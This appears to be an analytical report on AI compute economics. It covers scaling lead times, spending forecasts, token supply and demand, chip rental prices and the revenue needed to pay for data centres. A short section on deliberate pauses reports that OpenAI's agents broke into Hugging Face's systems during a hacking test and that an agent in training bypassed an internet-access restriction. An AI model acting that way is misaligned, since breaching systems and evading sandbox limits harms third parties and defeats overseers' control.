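Growth might slow before the leaders run out of share, because big projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) starts from the observation that nobody invests a thousand times more all at once. Investors put in perhaps ten times more, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and then decide about the next step. (When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.)

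Larger increases in compute take longer to carry out. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one to two years. The largest sites and the power plants to run them take two to three years. Around $300 billion of compute would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Investors then have to either commit to the next cluster before they know whether the last model was worth the investment, or wait until they do. Epoch AI expected them to wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

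The five-year delay is uncertain. Elsewhere, the same essay gives the effect of a tenfold increase as eight months, with four months also plausible. Builders can also finish faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed Colossus in 122 days. And the argument applies more to a developer's total compute than to its training runs. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger fraction of their chips. But about a third of past growth came from longer runs, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and runs can't lengthen much beyond a year.

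The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. The essay estimated from OpenAI's spending that its compute stock was growing about 2.2x a year, and that spending has since been growing 3x a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies planned the sites that opened in 2026 a year or more earlier, and any hesitation now would show up in 2028.

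Anthropic's financing is a better test of whether investors wait for proof of revenue. The company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme, much of which lenders committed before Anthropic's revenue took off. But the lenders had protection. Broadcom had promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, and lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for 2027, but it leaves open whether financing will become the limit when the sums are ten times larger and suppliers' promises have to grow with them.

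### A turn in 2027 or 2028

Several banks expect growth in spending to drop sharply soon. In October 2026 UBS said growth could peak in 2027 as investment strains the technology companies' cash flows, ANI reported. The following month the bank issued a forecast implying growth of 40% in 2027 and only 7% in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. JPMorgan's strategists expect spending nearly to double in 2027 and then level off. They predict a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028 when the outlook for the next quarter will be "basically flat", according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. They also note that builders raise money years ahead, so much of the construction due in 2027 is already funded.

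Forecasts like these have a poor recent record. In November 2025, UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?* had annual AI spending reaching $1.3 trillion in 2030, a level the bank now expects it to pass in 2027. In July 2026 UBS still expected the largest cloud companies to increase spending by only 25% in 2027, as told in Reuters' *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Companies' own plans have been no better a guide: Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that they had revised them upwards by 131% in the year to May 2026. (It also had annual growth easing from 85% in 2024 to an estimated 76% in 2026, so a gradual slowdown in percentage terms may already be under way.)

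Some suppliers don't expect a plateau. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, told investors that its AI-chip revenue would roughly double to $230 billion in the fiscal year ending in October 2028, according to UBS's *Can AI infrastructure spending sustain market confidence?* (2026). Broadcom could achieve that in a flat market by taking business from Nvidia, but a doubling at one of the largest suppliers is hard to reconcile with 7% growth overall.

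Compute growth could also slow before spending growth does. UBS expects memory spending to rise by more than total AI spending in 2027, mostly because of higher prices. According to figures in 钛媒体's *瑞银：全球AI领域资本支出2027年升至1.4万亿美元，九成增量来自内存涨价*, spending on everything else falls from $631 billion to $525 billion, or 17%. If each non-memory dollar bought 30% to 49% more processing power, the chips installed in 2027 would provide only 8% to 24% more compute than those installed in 2026. AI 2027 projects 2.4x growth in the same quantity. This calculation is crude, and a fall in non-memory spending is hard to reconcile with Broadcom's order book. Still, estimates of compute growth based only on total 2027 spending may be badly wrong.

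Compute would keep growing even if spending plateaued. AI 2027 puts production in 2027 at 60 million H100e and the stock at the end of that year at 100 million. If spending then stayed flat and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, makers would add 78 million H100e in 2028 and 101 million in 2029, and the stock would grow 1.8x and then 1.6x. Even with no improvement in chips, it would grow 1.6x and then 1.4x. You makes the same point when he says there is no reason to expect a "wall".

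But with a plateau, the companies would reach the limit on their share of the world's compute much sooner. In his example, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 36% of it at the end of 2027. If they quadrupled their compute in 2028 while the world's stock grew 1.8x, they would hold 80% by the end of that year. Without the plateau, they reach that share in late 2030.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of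 top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools.

Between these episodes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps need other companies or governments to agree.

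A short pause has little effect on how much compute a company needs. If the August pause had idled the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research and development for two weeks, the company would have lost 2% of its compute for the year and still owed the rent. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing newer models from both companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

Spending plans published after the pauses don't show a retreat. Asianet Newsable reported that Alphabet kept its 2026 capital spending plan and Meta raised the bottom of its range. But these are cloud and advertising companies, and their budgets are indirect evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic ordered. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, but most of that quarter came before Amodei's essay. It had also already signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How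 Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and commitments on that scale are hard to undo quickly.

An agreed limit on the pace of development could matter much more. Even then, chip orders might not fall much at first, because a developer with customers waiting could use its idle training chips to serve them. Orders would fall later if slower progress meant slower revenue growth.

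### What slower compute would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI's abilities. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

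In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments grow together, then

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log R}{dt}$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon and $R$ is all the compute used for research and training. The parameter $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and $\lambda/\beta$ measures how much extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress. With estimates of 0.45 and 0.95, the multiplier is about 0.9. Whatever its exact value, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

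To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the authors don't consider the test decisive.

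They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute stays near the trend until about 2028 and then slows. In that scenario, an agent that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would on trend. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. By the same logic, progress through 2027 would hardly change.

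The model leaves out AI systems that do the research themselves. If they could improve algorithms without much more compute for experiments, the link between compute growth and the horizon's growth would no longer hold. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. More recent measurements are a bigger problem for the model. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier figure, although by Whitfill and his co-authors' figures OpenAI's research compute grows at a steady rate through 2025. Something besides the amount of compute seems to have sped up progress, and it might continue to do so even if compute growth slowed.

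## The view that demand will exceed supply

A slowdown in building would matter more if customers already wanted more compute than the industry could supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla argued that this was close to happening. They estimated how many tokens per second the newest AI chips could produce and compared that with several rough measures of use. Supply was growing 3.4x a year and use about 10x.

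### From chips to tokens

The estimate covers the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI processing power. Both chips come in racks of 72. The estimate is based on every rack running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese model that anyone can download, and each user getting at least 35 tokens per second.

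A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and needs two operations per parameter, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. A GB200 rack can do that in 0.7 milliseconds, and relating the tokens to one another brings the total to about 1 ms per user. Moving data takes much less time, because the rack fetches the parameters from memory once for all users' prompts.

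During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the rack has to read all 500 GB of parameters again, which takes 0.87 ms. It also has to read each user's cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. For a 1,000-token answer, reading the parameters takes 868 ms in total, reading each user's cache adds 0.5 ms, and the arithmetic takes only about 0.5 ms per user. Memory bandwidth therefore limits how fast the rack can write answers, unlike the reading of prompts, which is limited by arithmetic speed.

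Providers take advantage of this by doing both at once. While the processors wait for memory during one group's answers, they start on the next group's prompts. The time to serve a group of $B$ users is then the total arithmetic or the total memory traffic, whichever takes longer:

$$t = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{ms}$$

In that time the rack writes 1,000 tokens for each user. A few values of $B$ give:

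| Users served together | Time to serve the group | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 s | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 330 |

In groups of up to 869 users, each extra user adds very little time, because one reading of the parameters serves the whole group. Beyond that, the processors are fully used, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit falls to 130 users, because longer prompts need disproportionately more arithmetic.

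Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises a rack's output 1.6 to 2 times while memory is the bottleneck, but doesn't help once the processors are busy. The full calculation, which includes this and some details that the formula leaves out, gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack and 36 billion for all the racks combined.

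Real racks produce fewer tokens than the unadjusted model predicts. Emberson and Sevilla adjusted their model to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX tests. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 ms per token. This lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second. The size of the correction is uncertain. The unadjusted model overestimated the output of the measured runs fivefold on average. The correction is smaller for full racks only because the error shrank as output rose, and the largest Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a full rack.

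After the correction, all the racks together could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts (typical of coding agents) and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Making the prompt 16 times longer therefore cuts output by a factor of 40. Depending on prompt length, total output would be 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for every person on earth.

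Chips running the most capable models would probably produce fewer tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs customers 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Emberson and Sevilla guess that half of GPT-5.5's price is profit margin and that Kimi's price barely covers its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much per token to serve, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many tokens running it as they would running Kimi.

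### Guessing at demand

The world's arithmetic capacity is growing 3.4x a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1x. The slower of the two limits growth in the long run, so the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4x a year.

Demand is much harder to measure. Google says it serves 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, very likely counting both prompts and answers. With eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 130 million output tokens per second. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion per second. Both totals have been growing about 10x a year.

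Emberson and Sevilla also asked what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at the biggest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. At these rates, the daily users would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

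The top of that range assumes that engineers typically spend as much as Apple's cap allows, so it does not measure demand at today's prices in the usual sense. If 14 million engineers spent $300 every day, they would pay about $1.5 trillion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annual run rate of $105 billion in August. Even 4 billion tokens per second is less than the 6 billion the racks could supply at the prompt length used to calculate that demand. It exceeds supply only if prompts are 128,000 tokens long, and $300 would also buy fewer output tokens at that length.

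The table shows when a shortage would arrive if use grew 10x a year and supply 3.4x a year from the end of 2025. It starts with Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens per second, converted to output tokens for each prompt length. The last column shows the case where only a fifth of the racks serve customers and the rest are training models, running experiments or waiting for installation.

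| Prompt length (tokens) | Supply (output tokens per second) | Use (output tokens per second) | Use overtakes supply if all racks serve customers | Use overtakes supply if a fifth do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | spring 2029 | autumn 2027 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | early 2029 | autumn 2027 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 39 million | spring 2028 | late 2026 |

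Counting the chips outside the estimate would push these dates back, and larger models would bring them forward. A crunch before the end of 2027 is plausible, but only if use grows fast and most of the chips are doing something other than serving customers. The earliest date also requires long prompts.

More recent evidence also supports this view, though none of it measures total demand. Epoch AI reported in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. That growth can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, and the researchers don't pay those prices themselves. TrendForce (2026), which tracks the memory market, found that heavy business users were consuming up to four times as many tokens as before.

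### Measuring chips by the agents they can run

The May model treats each request as a single prompt that the chips process from scratch. But a coding agent takes many turns, and each turn reuses most of the text from earlier ones. SemiAnalysis has since added a test based on recorded coding-agent traffic, because its older tests, with one prompt and one answer, did not capture this reuse or the agents' many calls to outside tools. When most of the text is already in the cache, the chips have little new text to process, and memory largely determines how many agents a chip can serve.

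*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. According to ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 matches eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), though its advantage in peak arithmetic speed is much smaller.

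Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the second quarter of 2026. Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold between those dates, while 8-bit processing grew 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for agent capacity growth, 4.2 to 5.1, reflects uncertainty about which chips the makers shipped. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, provides about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic.

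This narrows the gap with demand by less than the two growth rates suggest. The May model already included memory, so 4.6x should be compared with the 3.4x that Emberson and Sevilla used. If use grows 10x a year, the ratio of use to supply grows 2.2x a year instead of 2.9x. In the table above, with 128,000-token prompts and a fifth of the racks serving customers, this would delay the shortage by about four months, from late 2026 to early 2027.

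Supply may grow even more slowly than that. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if additions keep growing at that rate, annual growth in total capacity will gradually fall to 3.3x. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to handle only about 2.2 times as many agents as the GB300. The new index therefore implies about the same growth in supply for 2027 as the old model did.

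The index is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it against a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. If the index overstates every chip equally, the growth rate is still right. But if it overstates only Blackwell chips by that much, capacity grew between 3x and 4x during the year.

### Agents through 2027

A month earlier, Epoch AI had used a similar approach to look further ahead. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since memory is the bottleneck in chip production. They work out how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

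Running day and night on today's most capable models, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so that means roughly 33 million to 170 million agents at once. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. (The comparison is only of hours, and late data centres could leave some of the chips idle.)

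There may not be enough paid work for that many agents. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold annually, and if that continues it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. On these figures there would be a glut, with that fifth of the compute able to serve roughly three to five times as much paid work as customers would be buying.

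Within five months, Epoch AI published one extrapolation that pointed to a shortage and another that allowed for a surplus. They differ mainly in how they measure demand. The May article extrapolates tokens, including those in free search summaries, while the October one extrapolates sales. Sales are the better guide to whether customers will pay for the chips, but they also depend on supply, because a developer short of chips can't meet all the demand for its models.

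### Rents and rationing

Renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026, as would be expected if compute is scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported figures that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, compiled from Ornn Data's prices. Between January and October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent, although old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive. ixbt.com's account of the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100, so the exact increases are uncertain.

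The rise wasn't steady either. H100 and B200 prices fell about 23% from January during the first quarter and began to recover only in April and May. When the H100's price was 35% above its January level, it was about 75% above that low.

Price levels are even harder to pin down. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), also from ixbt.com, gives rents from the data firm Silicon Data. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares prices in actual deals with advertised ones. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the neocloud Nebius's on-demand chip prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the newest prices, which are "implied".

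| Chip | Measure | Dollars per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Silicon Data | just under 2 in January, nearly 3 in August |
| H100 | deals with neoclouds | 2.74 in mid-October |
| H100 | advertised, median | 3.53 in mid-October |
| H100 | Nebius, on demand | 3.85, then 4.50 from 1 October |
| B200 | Silicon Data | just under 5 in January, 5.50 to 5.80 in August |
| B200 | Nebius, on demand | 7.15, then 8.50 from 1 October |
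| B200 | implied | 9.52 on 28 November |
| B300 | Nebius, on demand | 7.85, then 9.50 from 1 October |
| B300 | implied | 10.85 on 28 November |

Depending on the measure, an H100 cost from $2.74 to $4.50 an hour in October, so comparing one measure with another could produce almost any trend. Silicon Data's B200 price rose about 15% by August, whereas Ornn's had more than doubled by October. Either rents nearly doubled in two months or the two firms are tracking different deals. Nebius' increases are the clearest evidence that rents rose, because one seller raised the prices of the same four chips by 17% to 21% on the same day. In the last week of November, the B200 price rose 4.7% and the B300 price fell 5.7%.

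Rents can also rise for reasons other than demand for tokens. More expensive memory raises the price of new chips, which lets owners of old ones charge more, and TrendForce expects memory prices to keep rising through 2027. Delays to new data centres would have a similar effect. Ornn's prices don't show how much each factor contributes. Still, the rent on a six-year-old chip would be unlikely to rise in a market with plenty of spare capacity.

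Rationing is the other sign of shortage. By May, Anthropic had cut its customers' usage quotas at peak hours and was offering incentives to use its models at other times. Most AI subscriptions have kept the same monthly price, so a smaller quota amounts to a price rise. But a company whose chips are overloaded in the afternoon and partly idle at night would also have reason to limit peak-hour use, so these limits alone don't show that there is a shortage at all hours.

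One developer's limits don't show that the world is short of compute, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic was able to rent all of Colossus 1 that same May. Anthropic lacked compute at least partly because other companies held the chips.

### How the gap could close

Token use can't keep growing faster than supply, because a chip has to produce every token that is used. The 10x figure from Google and Exponential View counts tokens that providers have already served, on hardware whose capacity was growing perhaps 3x to 5x a year. Smaller models, better software and higher chip utilization must have made up the difference. The counts therefore don't measure unmet demand, and comparing them with the output of one fixed model leaves out these improvements.

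For use to keep growing 10x a year while hardware grows 3.4x, each chip has to serve 2.9 times as many tokens every year. That doesn't look out of reach. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks had been falling 5x to 10x a year, which it attributes to economic forces such as competition, to better hardware and to more efficient algorithms. If hardware accounts for about 1.5x, the other causes account for 3.3x to 6.7x. Of these, only more efficient algorithms free up chips, because a provider that accepts a lower margin still needs as many chips as before. Cheaper tokens also attract new uses, which offset some of the saving.

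Higher prices would close the remaining gap between demand and supply. If a 1% increase in the price of tokens cut their use by 1%, and efficiency did not improve, prices would have to rise 2.9x a year to hold use down to supply. If the same increase cut use by 2%, a rise of 1.7x a year would be enough. The response to higher prices probably varies by customer. A company that saves hours of an engineer's time can absorb a much larger increase than someone asking a chatbot for recipes.

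Casual users could also switch to cheaper models. Li and Bye calculate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, compared with 33 million to 170 million on the most capable models. That is 11 to 58 times as many, enough to offset two to four years in which use grows 10x a year and supply grows 3.4x. Emberson and Sevilla expect the largest models to be used for work such as coding, where the best answer is worth a high price, and smaller models to soon match today's best.

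## The view that too much is being built

Critics of the building boom doubt that customers will pay enough for all this compute in the few years before the chips go out of date, though they mostly accept that people will find uses for it. Cheaper models would ease a shortage of compute, but they would also reduce what customers pay, and companies would still have to pay for the chips.

The research firm Gartner gave the starkest version of this view in October 2026, when it warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending was at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that owners might have to lower the equipment's value in their accounts. It also predicted that over 80% of neoclouds would no longer be independent by then. According to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly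 $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To cover that spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return, data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, but Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion.

The size of this gap depends heavily on when owners have to recover their spending. The $8.5 trillion exceeds all capital spending in the period, so even chips bought in 2030 would have to pay for themselves by that December. Owners would need less by then if they could recover the cost over the life of the equipment. UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030* gives total spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, which fits a path of $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026 and $0.2 trillion more each year after that. With a 12% cost of capital and the cost structure of a typical AI data centre, owners would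 need about $4.5 trillion by the end of 2030 if chips last five years, or $5.3 trillion if they last three. That would shrink the gap from $4.9 trillion to between $0.9 trillion and $1.7 trillion, but customers would have to keep paying for several more years. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

Gartner also assumes that at most 30% of AI revenue will go towards data centres and chips. Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* puts the revenue at $16.8 billion. Companies that add AI features to ordinary software spend a much smaller share, and 30% may be a fair average, but raising or lowering it by a few percentage points would change Gartner's result by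 hundreds of billions of dollars.

Spending forecasts also keep changing. Gartner raised its forecast of 2030 spending on data-centre systems by 58% in a single quarterly update, according to Software Strategies Blog. Most of the $6 trillion is still unspent, and companies can cancel some of it if they see revenue falling short.

The neocloud prediction is harder to assess. In June, Gartner (2026) had expected neoclouds to win 20% of a $267 billion market by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible if a few survivors take nearly all of that share. But in October Gartner put spending on rented AI infrastructure at only $66 billion in 2027. Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay SpaceX a total of about $48 billion a year once it delivers all the capacity, so either Gartner leaves out deals of this kind or its estimate is too low. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*,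 CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that the company's signed contracts more than cover its debt, but that helps only if the customers can pay.

### The revenue gap since 2023

David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture capital firm, made the argument before Gartner did, in a September 2023 essay called *AI's $200B Question*. He assumed that every dollar spent on Nvidia's chips meant about another dollar spent on running them, and that the companies using them needed a 50% gross margin. Customers would therefore have to pay four dollars for every dollar of chips. When he repeated the calculation in June 2024, the required revenue was $600 billion. In September 2025 Bain, a consultancy, estimated that AI would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing and would fall $800 billion short.

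Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). A year of sales at that rate would require $1.7 trillion of revenue under Cahn's rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August. The gap is large, but chips bought in one year earn money for several, and many of them improve advertising and search at companies that don't report the benefit as AI revenue.

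AI revenue has also grown fast. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 10x a year and OpenAI's 3.4x since each passed $1 billion, although Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year since July 2025. The two companies' combined run rate then rose 3.5-fold between January and August. It would have to roughly double every year from August for the two companies alone to reach Bain's $2 trillion by the end of 2030.

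Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter still compounds to 4.4x a year. But under exponential growth, each quarter adds more revenue than the last, and Anthropic's third quarter added less. The percentages imply that revenue rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, which is an increase of $6.8 billion followed by one of $5.2 billion. One quarter is weak evidence that growth is no longer exponential, and a shortage of compute may have held back sales.

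The same quarter's results are good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim. Anthropic's revenue covered all the compute it used, including for training, with nearly $7 billion left for staff and everything else. But revenue has not yet covered the far larger amounts of compute the company has agreed to rent.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

The required revenue is easier to check for a single data centre. Epoch AI modelled a site with 1 GW of IT power, filled with Nvidia GB200s and owned by an American hyperscaler. It costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Roughly $0.6 billion of the running cost is electricity, at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71% average use.

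To compare the two amounts, Epoch AI turns the up-front cost into equal annual payments, as a mortgage does:

$$A = K \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Here $K$ is the purchase price, $r$ is the annual cost of capital and $n$ is the life in years. Epoch AI's published factors imply that roughly $24 billion goes to servers and networking and $14 billion to the building and its power supply. The table below uses a 12% cost of capital, the same as Gartner's required return, and assumes the building lasts 20 years.

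| Chip life | Annual cost of computing equipment | Total annual cost | Rent needed per chip per hour | Customer sales needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10.0 billion | $12.8 billion | $3.05 | $21.3 billion |
| 5 years | $6.7 billion | $9.4 billion | $2.25 | $15.7 billion |
| 6 years | $5.8 billion | $8.6 billion | $2.05 | $14.4 billion |

The rent column assumes that tenants use all 480,000 or so chips day and night. The last column assumes that an AI developer rents the site at cost and keeps 40% of its sales after paying for compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. (Epoch AI's own totals are $8.5 billion in the main case and about $13 billion with a three-year life.)

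Chip life matters more than the interest rate. At an interest rate of 15%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026, the five-year total rises by $0.9 billion. Cutting chip life from five years to three adds $3.3 billion.

Rents were well above these levels in 2026. Silicon Data had the B200, the chip inside the GB200 system, at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August. Owners can't count on that for five years, of course. But if rents fell 30% every year, a first-year rent of $3.77 would still cover all the costs, and if they halved every year, $5.12 would. So chips that went to work at August's prices could pay for themselves even if the market deteriorated badly. (A tenant who rents a whole gigawatt will probably pay less than the market price for a few chips, which makes this somewhat too cheerful.)

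The critics' best reply is that running costs are low. Once a site is built, running it costs about 21 cents per chip per hour, less than a tenth of the hourly rent its owner needs over five years. In a glut, an owner with idle chips gains by renting them out for anything above 21 cents. Rents could therefore fall by nine-tenths before owners started switching chips off, and everyone who had bought at full price would lose money.

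Sales per gigawatt are less reassuring than rents. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, when it and Anthropic together had a run rate of about $30 billion. Even if OpenAI had earned all of that, it would have made $16 billion per gigawatt, about what is needed if chips last five years. It earned less, so it fell short, though sales have risen a great deal since. Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed in October that a gigawatt can bring in about $40 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. To earn that much from rent, the owner of Epoch AI's site would have to charge $9.50 per chip per hour, which is close to the implied B200 price in late November, and keep every chip rented all year.

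### Why estimates of the cost differ

Huang put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion in the same speech, while Epoch AI puts it at $38 billion. Other estimates range from $30 billion to $100 billion, and most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which chips are used and what counts as a gigawatt.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion | GB200 |
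| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | IT power |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | about $30 billion | facility power |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | $38 billion | GB200, IT power |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | $47 billion | Vera Rubin, apparently facility power |
| Huang, June 2026 | $50–60 billion, soon $80–100 billion | whole site |

Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the first estimate from Bernstein, a broker. Bernstein's analyst thought Nvidia's higher figures reflected later chips that would cost more per rack. Epoch AI's two older estimates come from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Both are for the same kind of site and differ only in which power is counted. Huang's June figures are in El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026).

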